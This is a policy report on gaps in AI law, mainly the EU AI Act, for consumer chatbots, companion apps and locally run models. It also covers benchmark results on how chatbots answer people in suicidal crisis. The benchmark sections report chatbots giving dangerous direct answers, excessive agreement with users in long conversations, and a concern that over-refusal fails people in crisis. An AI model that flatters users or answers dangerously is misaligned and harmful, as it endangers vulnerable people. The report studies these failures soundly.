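# AI harms that laws on professional deployers do not reach: consumer chatbots, companion apps and locally run models

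## Who holds duties under AI law

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mainly by placing duties on particular people and companies, called duty-holders. These duties include testing a product before selling it, keeping records, warning the people it affects, and no longer using a system that goes wrong. The first comprehensive law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024 and amended in July 2026. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which are mostly tools for professional uses such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers. These duties apply mainly to the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them.

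Much harm from AI arises where no professional deployer is involved. A person may confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, or grow attached to a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over time. Another may download a model and use it to make sexual images of a classmate on a home computer. Harms like these can escape AI law because nobody has a duty to act (a missing duty-holder), because the existing duty does not cover the harm (a narrow duty), or because nobody can carry out or enforce a duty that does cover it (an unenforceable duty). Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of the parties involved.

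### One model, from its developer to the person affected

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that trains a large language model and offers it to other businesses is a provider. The amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, for money or free of charge. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. Its provider must document it and pass information to those companies. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce what the EU calls systemic risks, such as help with large cyberattacks.

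A second company builds a CV-screening tool on the model and sells it under its own name, which makes it a provider too, in this case of an AI system. The tool's intended purpose (the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents) is recruitment, which is on the high-risk list. A bank then buys the tool and runs job applications through it. The bank is the deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act also use a CV-tool developer and a bank to explain the two roles. The applicant is the affected person, who has some rights and no duties. The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and must explain a decision with legal effects to an applicant who asks.

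The same model can also reach people without going through a bank. If a third company turns it into a companion app and lists the app in an app store, that company is a provider. The store's role is less clear. It seems to fit the Act's definition of a distributor, which is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. However, the Act leaves the EU's separate liability rules for online intermediaries unchanged. A customer who installs the app for personal, non-professional use is not a deployer under the Act.

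The developer can also publish the model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download this open-weight model from a model host (a website that offers model files), alter it and run it on a private computer. The host's position is even less clear, because the definition of a distributor covers AI systems but does not mention models.

*How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?*, the Future of Life Institute's (2025) questionnaire for businesses, lists three changes that turn a deployer, importer or distributor into a provider: putting its own name on the system, changing the intended purpose, or substantially modifying it. A firm that used an ordinary chatbot to rank job candidates would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original maker would then have to cooperate with the firm and share documentation and known failure modes,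 unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system.

The word "operator" causes confusion because its meaning varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, it covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and the rest of the supply chain, while in US state laws it often means the company running a chatbot.

In the bank example, the user and the affected person are different people, which is often not the case in private use. *Recital 13*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, notes that use may affect persons other than the deployer. When a lonely person talks to a companion app, the user is usually the one at risk. In the case of the classmate's images, the user and the affected person are different people, but neither is an organisation.

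### Why lawmakers chose the deployer

Lawmakers gave duties to deployers as well as providers because some risks come from how people use a system rather than from its design. Much product-safety law, by contrast, puts every duty on the manufacturer. *Recital 93 Notification and information of persons by the deployer*, on ai-act-law.eu, says deployers are "best placed to understand" the concrete use, including who is likely to be affected and which of those people are vulnerable. For example, a bank can know that it will use a CV tool on applicants returning from long illness, but the tool's maker cannot.

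Deployers know the context in which an AI system is used, but they can also monitor the system and keep records. Lawmakers gave these last two reasons in *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers* (ai-act-law.eu). A bank, for example, has staff to supervise the tool and sees hundreds of applications, so it may notice a pattern that no single applicant could. Authorities can also locate a bank and fine it, and it has money to pay. The EU AI Act even allows fines on the EU's own institutions, up to €750,000 for most breaches.

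Deployers, called "users" in the original proposal for the AI Act, had lighter duties in that version. An analysis on DataGuidance from the negotiations described those duties as minimal: following the instructions, using relevant input data and monitoring the system. It criticized the proposal for not requiring users to assess the effect on fundamental rights or consult the groups affected, even though harm depends on context. The final Act partly addressed this by requiring some deployers to carry out a rights assessment.

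The reasons for placing duties on professional deployers apply only partly to private users. Private users know the context best, including why they are asking a chatbot about sleeping pills. But they have no colleague to supervise the exchange, see one conversation rather than hundreds, and may be the people the duty would protect. It would be absurd to require someone in a crisis to monitor the system for signs of risk, and worse to fine them for failing. Exempting private users from these duties is therefore defensible, but nobody else automatically takes over the work a professional deployer would do.

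### What deployers must do, and from when

Under the Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions and, where the deployer controls the input data, make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
- monitor the system, and if there is reason to think it poses a risk, alert the provider or distributor and the authorities and suspend use;
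- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- tell workers before using such a system on them, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Some deployers must also assess the likely impact on fundamental rights before first using a system. This applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs, and then notify the authority. A commercial bank therefore needs this assessment to score borrowers but generally not to screen job applicants.

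None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued for more time because the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that companies would follow. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

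Until December 2027, the bank owes its applicants nothing under these provisions, though data protection and discrimination law still apply to it. Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans took effect in February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI in August 2026. Providers must meet many of these requirements, so the parts of the Act now in force depend less on there being a professional deployer than the postponed parts do.

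### Who can see a harmful use, and who can stop it

For private use, sorting the products by who can see and stop a harmful use is more practical than sorting them by legal label.

With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, every message passes through the company's servers, where the AI runs. The company can keep the conversation, scan it for signs of danger, refuse to answer, change the model for everybody at once or close an account. It is better placed than the bank to notice harm, because it sees millions of users while the bank sees only its own applicants. But even developers cannot predict exactly how a chatbot will answer, and spotting a suicidal user requires a person or a machine to read messages the user believed were private. Outsiders can see very little of what happens on these services. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on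 Technology and Science, found no independent, verifiable safety testing, incident reporting or effective safeguards for commercial chatbots.

A companion app normally works the same way, with more parties involved. The company that runs the app holds the user's account and perhaps months of intimate history. If it rents its model from another firm, that firm handles the text, typically without knowing much about the user. The app store can remove the app but does not see the conversations. JCOTS concluded that policy should not separate companion apps from general chatbots that people use for company, since the risks come from the underlying technology and from design features such as flattery, a human-like manner and a tendency to prolong conversations. The commission's view holds up on who can see and stop harm, because in both cases it is the company running the service.

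Only the user sees what a model on a private computer produces. Under the AI Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a model host can do something close to this by deleting the file. "Recall" means getting a system back, taking it out of service or disabling it after people have it, which no one has the means to do for a downloaded model. The definition of recall also mentions only systems made available to deployers, so on a literal reading it never covered private users' copies. If the user is deliberately causing harm, no one else can see and stop it.

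### How many people use chatbots

Private use of chatbots is now common. According to the polling organisation Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, about half of US adults use chatbots, and about a quarter of all adults use them daily. The share using chatbots was a third in 2024, although Pew changed the question in between. JCOTS cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots and 28 percent of all teenagers used them almost daily.

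Edison Research's *Weekly Insights* (2026) estimated that 65 percent of US adults, or 175.5 million people, were using AI weekly by late May 2026, up from 52 percent in February. The trend is more believable than the level, because Edison's February figure for *weekly* use was already above Pew's figure for *any* use in the same month, so the two firms are evidently not measuring quite the same thing. NORC (2026), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, also found growth, with daily use in personal life rising from 15 to 21 percent between April and November 2025. Between half and two thirds of American adults is a reasonable estimate for mid-2026.

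Lawmakers wrote the deployer duties for professional use, but more people in the EU use generative AI tools privately than at work. In 2025, 32.7 percent of people aged 16 to 74 used these tools, 25.1 percent for personal purposes and 15.1 percent for work, with some doing both, according to the official statistics in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

Most of this use is mundane. *Americans and AI 2026*, the full report on Pew's February survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), lists searching for information as the most common purpose among US adults. One in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support, and The Next Web (2026) gives Pew's figure for companionship as 4 percent. JCOTS gives a combined figure of 14 percent, apparently by adding the two, which would count anyone who does both twice. A British survey that JCOTS also cites found that about a third of respondents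 had turned to chatbots for emotional support in the past year, so estimates depend heavily on who is surveyed and how.

Companion apps account for a small part of the emotional support that adults seek from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT and 3 percent used Character.ai, the only companion service on its list. Even if every Character.ai user went there for emotional support, around seven in ten of the adults who seek such support from a chatbot would be getting it elsewhere, most likely from a general product. All seven brands on Pew's list are hosted services, and none of these surveys measures how many people run a model at home.

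## How private use drops out of the law

Four provisions of the EU's AI Act together exempt private use: the definition of a deployer, an exclusion for personal activity, the test for high-risk systems, and the split of transparency duties in Article 50. Each exempts something different, so it matters which one leaves a given harm uncovered. The exclusion for personal activity matters very little for a depressed person talking to a chatbot.

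### The definition of a deployer and the personal-use exclusion

Article 3(4), the definition of a deployer, leaves out personal, non-professional use. Article 2(10) adds that the Act does not apply to the obligations of deployers who are natural persons (individuals rather than organisations) using AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". Together these rules form the personal-use exclusion. They overlap almost completely. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is not a deployer under Article 3(4), so they have no obligations for Article 2(10) to remove. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, a survey of the Act's exemptions, also find the wording odd and ask how a regulation can apply or not apply to obligations.

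The exclusion removes the user's duties but not the provider's. The European Commission's 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of someone who runs facial recognition at their own front door, who has no deployer duties even if they have to pass footage to the police. In a second example, an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately has no deployer duties either, but the system remains high-risk and its provider must meet every high-risk requirement. A product can therefore fall under the high-risk rules even if only private people use it.

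Article 2(10) does not mention providers. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke marked up, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". Read literally, these provisions could make a hobbyist who builds a voice-cloning tool from a downloaded model its provider, with a duty to mark its output. An authority is unlikely to take that view, because a provider must also act under its own name or trademark, and a hobbyist working alone hardly does.

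### High-risk status depends on the provider's stated purpose

Outside regulated products such as medical devices, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is on a list in the Act. The list mainly covers decisions that institutions make about people, such as those on hiring, credit, school places and benefits. Emotion recognition is one of the few entries that an individual might plausibly use at home.

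A general chatbot does not join the high-risk list just because people use it as a counsellor, since classification depends on the purpose its provider states. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour, but a provider has to plan for it only if the system is already high-risk. A chatbot's classification therefore stays the same even if its provider knows from its own logs that thousands of people ask it about suicide.

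A firm that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job candidates becomes a provider because it has changed the chatbot's purpose, and Article 25 extends this rule to any "other third-party". It is unclear under the Act whether a parent who has a chatbot rank applicants for a nanny's job also becomes a provider. The parent is hiring for the household and earns nothing from it, which suggests that the exclusion for personal use applies. But recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, and the exclusion removes only the duties of deployers.

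### How Article 50 divides the transparency duties

Article 50 is the part of the Act most relevant to everyday use of chatbots and image generators. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Of its four duties, only the two that bind providers still apply when the use is private.

| Duty under Article 50 | Who holds it | When the user is a private person |
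|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | Provider | Still applies |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Provider | Still applies |
| Tell people that an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is in use on them | Deployer | Drops out |
| Label deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed | Deployer | Drops out |

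According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), providers cannot meet the disclosure duty by burying a notice in the terms and conditions or by calling the chatbot an "assistant". They may skip the notice only where there is almost no doubt that the other party is a machine. Where users may become attached to the system, as with AI companions, the provider may have to repeat the notice periodically. If a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, the system must answer honestly.

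Marking is a technical duty, and the mark must survive both ordinary editing and deliberate attempts to remove it. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Viewers cannot normally see such a mark, so a professional who publishes a deepfake must add a label that people can notice without special tools. Nobody has to add that label when an unpaid individual publishes the same deepfake, because neither the individual nor the website or platform that carries it is a deployer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks and help people detect fakes, but the AI Act does not require them to. The largest platforms have separate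 duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

### Where personal use ends

The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines try to distinguish personal from professional use. Under them, a person acts professionally if they gain an "economic benefit on a regular basis" from the activity, or if it is otherwise part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. A student who has AI write their homework is outside the rules, as is a family that puts deepfakes of its members on a Christmas card, although the provider of the image generator still has to mark the pictures. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

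The rules also do not cover someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and spreads it on social media. The technology site Notebookcheck describes the distinction as depending on money, not reach. By its reading, a monetised YouTube channel or an Instagram account with paid partnerships will usually count as professional. An unpaid account with a million followers can therefore post a realistic fake of a politician without a label, while a potter who regularly sells mugs to two hundred followers must label a fake celebrity endorsement. The hardest influencer cases will be those at the start of a career, because the guidelines do not set how many payments make a benefit regular.

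When employees follow their company's instructions, the company is the deployer, not the employees. A volunteer who makes a fake video for a charity's fundraising campaign is likewise acting on the charity's behalf. The charity cannot rely on Article 2(10) because it is an organisation, and if it is acting in a professional capacity, it must label the video. If the volunteer makes the same video on their own initiative and posts it on their own account, the use looks personal. Fan clubs and neighbourhood groups with no legal form and no income fall between these two cases, and it is hard to say who the deployer would be, if anyone.

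The European Commission had first planned a narrower exclusion. In its *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), published in May, the exclusion did not cover crime or publicly sharing a deepfake that could affect debate on matters of public interest, even where nobody made money. In the draft's example, a resident who posts a fake video of the town's mayor to criticise local policy would have had to label it. The July text drops both limits from its account of the exclusion.

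In its *Contribution to the European Commission's consultation on the draft guidelines* (2026), the think tank Interface asked the Commission to confirm expressly that non-consensual sexual deepfakes fall outside the exclusion, even when the abuse happens in a private chat. The final passage does not include this confirmation. But the 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices treat criminal activity as never purely personal, and the July guidelines refer readers back to them for the exclusions in general. So a person who commits a crime with a deepfake may still be a deployer with a duty to label it. The 2025 guidelines limit this to crime, so someone who only breaks data protection or consumer law stays within the exclusion and is subject to those laws instead.

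The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects the exclusion for private use to be read narrowly. That may prove right for crime, but the Commission has read the exclusion broadly for social media.

### One model, three harms

A harm can escape the law because no one has a relevant duty, because the duty is too narrow, or because the duty can't be enforced. These three problems are easiest to tell apart when the technology is the same in each case. Suppose one general-purpose model handles both text and speech. A firm uses it to rank job applicants. A depressed man asks it for advice late at night. Someone else uses it to clone a neighbour's voice and sends the neighbour's sister a message in that voice.

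The applicants are the best protected, at least on paper. As in the bank example, the Act imposes duties on both a provider and a deployer from December 2027.

In the depressed man's case there is a duty-holder too, the company that offers the chatbot. It has to make sure he knows he is talking to a machine, which he has known all along. Article 50 does not cover the quality of the advice. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation could apply in an extreme case, and the European Commission expects chatbot providers to build in safeguards against such manipulation, but bad advice alone does not qualify.

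The man is unprotected because the list of high-risk purposes does not cover the system he uses, and because Article 50 deals with disclosure, not with the content of a conversation. Deleting the personal-use exclusion would not make him safer. He would become the deployer of a system that is not high-risk, and he would have almost no obligations.

The exclusion does matter for the cloned voice, because without it the sender would have had to label the message. The provider must still mark the audio, but the sister hears only a familiar voice on her phone, and nobody has to check the recording for a mark. If the sender ran the model on a private computer and switched off the marking step, the provider's duty cannot be enforced for that copy. If the message asks for money, it is probably fraud, and criminal law applies to the sender wherever the model ran, but the police still have to identify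 the sender.

Private use can fall outside the law in three ways, each needing a different fix. If the law makes no one responsible, lawmakers can name someone. If a duty is too narrow, they can widen it. If a duty cannot be enforced, they usually have to make it apply earlier, before the publisher releases the model file.

### How the EU court narrowed a similar exemption

Data protection law has had a similar exemption since the 1990s. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. In two leading cases, the Court of Justice narrowly interpreted the same words in the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive.

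The first was *Lindqvist*, in 2003. Bodil Lindqvist, a catechist in a Swedish parish, had made web pages at home to help parishioners prepare for confirmation. The pages gave details about 18 colleagues, whom she had not told, including that one had injured a foot and was on half-time medical leave. Although she was not running a business, the Court held that the exemption covers only private and family life, and that publishing data on the internet to an indefinite number of people clearly falls outside it.

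In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner had put a camera under the eaves of his family's house after repeated attacks on it. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, Ryneš gave the recording to the police, and one of the suspects challenged the camera. The Court held that filming even part of a public space is not a purely personal activity. It added that the authorities could still take account of his interest in protecting his home and family, so losing the exemption did not make the camera illegal.

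The test in the data protection cases is whether an activity reaches beyond the private sphere, while the test in the Commission's reading of the AI Act is whether it is professional, so the same act can be treated differently under the two laws. A person who posts a deepfake of a classmate on an open social media account has no duty to label it under the July guidelines. Under *Lindqvist*, the same person is responsible for processing the classmate's personal data, needs a lawful basis for it and may have to delete it. Front-door facial recognition is free of deployer duties under the AI Act, but if the camera also covers the pavement, its owner is subject to the GDPR under *Ryneš*. Data protection law therefore imposes duties on some people who have none as deployers under the AI Act. It probably does not cover the cloned voice message, which went to one person, and it does not require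 a label.

The Court could narrow the AI Act's exclusion in the same way, on the grounds that the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights and that "purely personal" should mean roughly the same in both laws. The Commission's May draft was close to this view, and its example of a mayor resembles the Lindqvist case. The wording of Article 3(4) supports a wider exclusion. It defines who counts as a deployer, omits the word "purely", and contrasts personal activity with professional activity where the GDPR refers to "household" activity. Both readings seem open, and authorities will follow the wider exclusion until a case reaches the Court.

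### Colorado and South Korea

Some other legislatures have covered private users in different ways, but more have left them out. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. It defined a deployer as someone doing business in Colorado, so it needed no exclusion for private users. It also kept ordinary question-answering chatbots out of the high-risk category if they were subject to a policy against harmful content and did not help to make such decisions. The Act offered the depressed man in the example little more than a notice that he was dealing with AI.

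The Act never took effect in that form. The legislature moved its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which is due to start in January 2027. The new law mostly requires notices and explanations for people affected by those decisions. It still covers businesses that make decisions about people, so private conversations remain outside it.

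South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on "AI business operators", who either develop AI or use someone else's AI to offer products and services. Anyone who receives such a product or service is a "user" and has no duties. On this wording, a firm that buys a hiring tool for its own use also seems to be a user, whereas EU law distinguishes professional use from private use. A job applicant in Korea may therefore be worse off than one in the EU.

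Korea's approach to deepfakes is stronger in one respect, because the business operator that supplies realistic artificial sound, images or video must make clear that they are AI-generated, whoever asked for them. A private person who makes a fake on a Korean service should therefore get one that already carries a notice, whereas a European would get one with an invisible mark. But the law requires that the *user* can recognise the content as artificial, and the user already knows this. If the user crops out the notice before sending the picture on, they breach no duty in the Act. The fines are also small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

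### The case for leaving private users out

According to Constantino and van der Linden, private use is excluded mainly because people do not want the law to regulate what they do at home, and because enforcing AI rules there would invade privacy far more than most private uses of AI could justify. Other laws also exempt private use. The GDPR does so for personal address books, and copyright law lets people make copies at home. Criminal law already applies to serious crimes by individuals, whether or not they used AI.

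This argument is convincing for use that stays at home, because checking whether the depressed man had complied with a duty would mean reading his conversations.

The privacy argument is weaker when private use affects other people. Constantino and van der Linden give the examples of guests who do not know that their host's voice assistant may be recording them, and of people who let an AI answer their private messages. They call it "a serious gap" that people who use AI to communicate with others need not disclose it. The privacy argument is also weak for public posts, because an authority can see an unlabelled deepfake on an open account without entering anyone's home. Criminal law covers fraud and threats, but a realistic fake of the mayor may be legal and still mislead a town before a vote.

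The better argument for excluding public posts is that regulating them would be disproportionate. Authorities that normally supervise companies would have to deal with millions of individuals, many of them joking or making a political point, and some people would stop posting lawful satire for fear of a fine. The Act already has a lighter labelling rule for evidently satirical and artistic work, which would reduce that fear but not remove it.

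It is also unclear how much good the missing labels would do. Interface cites research finding that people are just as persuaded by messages labelled as AI-generated as by unlabelled ones. Impersonation is different from persuasion, because a clear warning that the voice was fake would have kept the neighbour's sister from being fooled. But the person who sent the voice message wanted to fool her, and would have left the warning off whether or not the Act required it. A labelling duty on private users would mostly work on people who post misleading fakes without meaning to deceive, like the mayor's critic in the May draft.

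## General chatbots used as therapist, doctor or adviser

How a provider describes its chatbot largely determines whether the EU's strictest safety rules protect a depressed person who asks it for advice. Companies offer ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as general assistants, not as therapists, doctors or lawyers. The rules for medical products depend on a declared medical purpose, so they usually do not apply to these assistants, however many people use them for medical purposes.

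### When software counts as a medical device

A system that gives therapy or medical advice is normally high-risk under the AI Act only if it is a medical device that the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an outside body to check before sale. The Future of Life Institute's website on the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains how this works for AI therapy. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. Authorities look for that purpose in the instructions for use, advertising and other public statements.

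EU guidance treats software for assessing, monitoring and managing depression as a medical device. Software for "life-style and well-being purposes" is not one, even though a depression app and a well-being app may contain the same mood questionnaires, exercises and videos. The EU Medical Device Regulation also excludes general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it. A general chatbot could still qualify as a device if its provider gave it a medical purpose alongside its other purposes. US law is similar, since the Food and Drug Administration's authority over software as a device depends on the software's intended use.

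From August 2028, the AI Act may require a company that builds a depression tool and advertises it as one to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and arrange human oversight, while a company whose general chatbot gives the same advice has none of these duties.

The law puts the heaviest burden on what seems to be the safest kind of product, chatbots designed for clinical use. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), a review of 11 studies from 2021 to 2025, found that these chatbots were meaningfully effective, while general chatbots misjudged intermediate levels of suicide risk. Commercial mental health apps without clinical validation did worst. In one of the studies, 48 percent of the commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services. The studies predate the current models, and clinical products may do better partly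 because regulators demand evidence from them.

The same rules also hinder research, which is part of why regulators lack evidence about companion chatbots. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Goutbeek argues that studying their harms in a clinical setting would turn the chatbots into medical devices and so trigger the rules.

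### Terms of use and foreseeable misuse

A provider's own statements help to define its chatbot's intended purpose, so the provider can protect itself by writing in its terms of use that the chatbot does not replace a doctor, therapist or lawyer. This disclaimer is easy to add, and the provider need not check whether anyone follows it.

A disclaimer in the terms of use does not settle whether a chatbot is a medical device if the company's advertising contradicts it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes ChatGPT as potentially "a supportive space for people to process what they’re feeling". That sounds more like well-being than treatment, so it probably does not make ChatGPT a medical device. A promise to relieve users' depression would be much harder to reconcile with a disclaimer.

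Only providers of high-risk systems have to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider of a high-risk depression app, for example, has to consider that someone in acute danger might talk to the app instead of calling an ambulance, but the provider of a general chatbot does not. The rule about changing a system's purpose does not help either, because the only person who has changed the purpose is the user asking for help.

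The same gap exists for legal and political advice. The high-risk list includes AI intended to help judges apply the law or to influence how people vote, but not a general chatbot that a tenant asks about an eviction notice or a voter asks about a registration deadline.

### How many people tell ChatGPT about a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress in a given week. The table shows them alongside the company's test scores before and after an update to its default model. The numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the figure used in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

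| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Answers meeting OpenAI's standard in hard test cases, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% → 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% → 92% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% → 97% |

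The groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added together. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

These estimates are rough because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. If 1,500 in every million users were planning suicide, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it does not give a false-alarm rate in its post. The detector may also miss people who only hint at their plans, which would lower the estimates.

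The figures also measure distress, not harm from the chatbot. Many of these people would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and talking to it may have helped some of them. JCOTS found little evidence so far of a causal link between chatbot design and emotional harm across the population. It also cites more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbot use that *The New York Times* documented within a year. Cases like these have led to lawsuits over deaths.

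By OpenAI's own standard, the earlier version of GPT-5 gave a good answer in only about a quarter of the test cases involving psychosis, mania and similar problems. The company deliberately chose difficult cases, so the scores do not describe typical conversations. About seven weeks after releasing that version, OpenAI improved these answers for all users of its default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. No high-risk duty required the update, and none would have required it sooner.

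Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers. They also disagreed in roughly a quarter of their judgements, which puts some limit on how precisely a law could define a good answer.

### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Researchers outside the chatbot companies have run larger tests since then. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 30 questions related to suicide, which clinicians had already rated by how dangerous a direct answer would be. They asked each question 100 times through each chatbot's public website and 100 times through its API, the connection other companies use to build products on a model, and collected 30,000 answers in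 total.

The chatbots answered the most dangerous questions directly 4.6 percent of the time on the public websites and 24.8 percent of the time through the API. For the next most dangerous group, the rates were 48.4 and 80.1 percent. Some low-risk questions ask for help and should get a direct answer. But on the most dangerous questions, the website versions were clearly safer, probably because their companies add filters and instructions that the bare model lacks.

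Many smaller apps use models through an API. The researchers tested the API without added instructions, so an app whose developer takes some care will probably fall between the two results. But the high-risk rules do not require the developer to add the missing safeguards unless it declares a medical purpose.

A good response does more than avoid dangerous information. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the user's side of each conversation and listed what a good reply should contain. The best model met 88.4 percent of these criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4 percent. Reference answers prepared by clinicians scored 98.7 percent, but the clinicians could see the criteria.

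The median model met 94.5 percent of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46 percent of those for calming the situation. Even when a model fully recognised a crisis, it left out at least one recommended source of help, such as the right crisis service, 35.3 percent of the time. Most of these incomplete conversations still offered some way to reach a person, but in 18 percent of them the final reply offered none. The best model scored 74.6 percent on calming the situation, so the technology can do better than the median score.

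Longer conversations went worse than single exchanges. In a small side study, testers tried to elicit violations from one inexpensive model over about 40 exchanges, and 18 of the 20 conversations contained at least one, most often excessive agreement with the user. This is weak evidence of how often violations happen with ordinary users, but a person who confides in a chatbot every night has conversations of this length.

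*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It ran 33 models, in 125 configurations, through 200 simulated conversations of up to 20 turns, some harmless and the rest about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, and the best models scored above 95 on the measures most closely tied to risk. Models were weakest at finding out more about the danger, for instance by asking about a plan, with scores from 22 to 93.

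The two benchmarks are scored differently, so 88 on one does not contradict 96 on the other. Both suggest that the best models now respond well in most simulated crises, and that a user's safety depends heavily on which model the product uses. No legal minimum narrows the differences between models. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), a review of the research, found no agreed standard even for how a chatbot should identify a crisis.

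Safeguards outside the conversation can fail too. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) described a report that alerts meant for parents of suicidal teenagers had not worked. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media also rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

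### What people gain from asking a chatbot

For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how language models handle mental health crises, notes that almost half of the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. Chatbots are also available at any hour, and people who feel ashamed may find them easier to talk to than a person.

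*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* cites a handful of studies suggesting that generative AI tools for mental health can improve symptoms and well-being. Most of that evidence is about tools built for mental health care, so it is only indirect evidence that general chatbots help.

The benefits count against the simplest legal fix, treating every chatbot that discusses depression as a medical device. Providers could avoid the cost by making their chatbots refuse to discuss it. Rein and colleagues argue that refusal is the wrong response to someone in crisis, and a rule that led to more refusals could leave people worse off. A duty to respond competently would fit the evidence better than a duty to avoid the subject.

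### Wrong answers about voting

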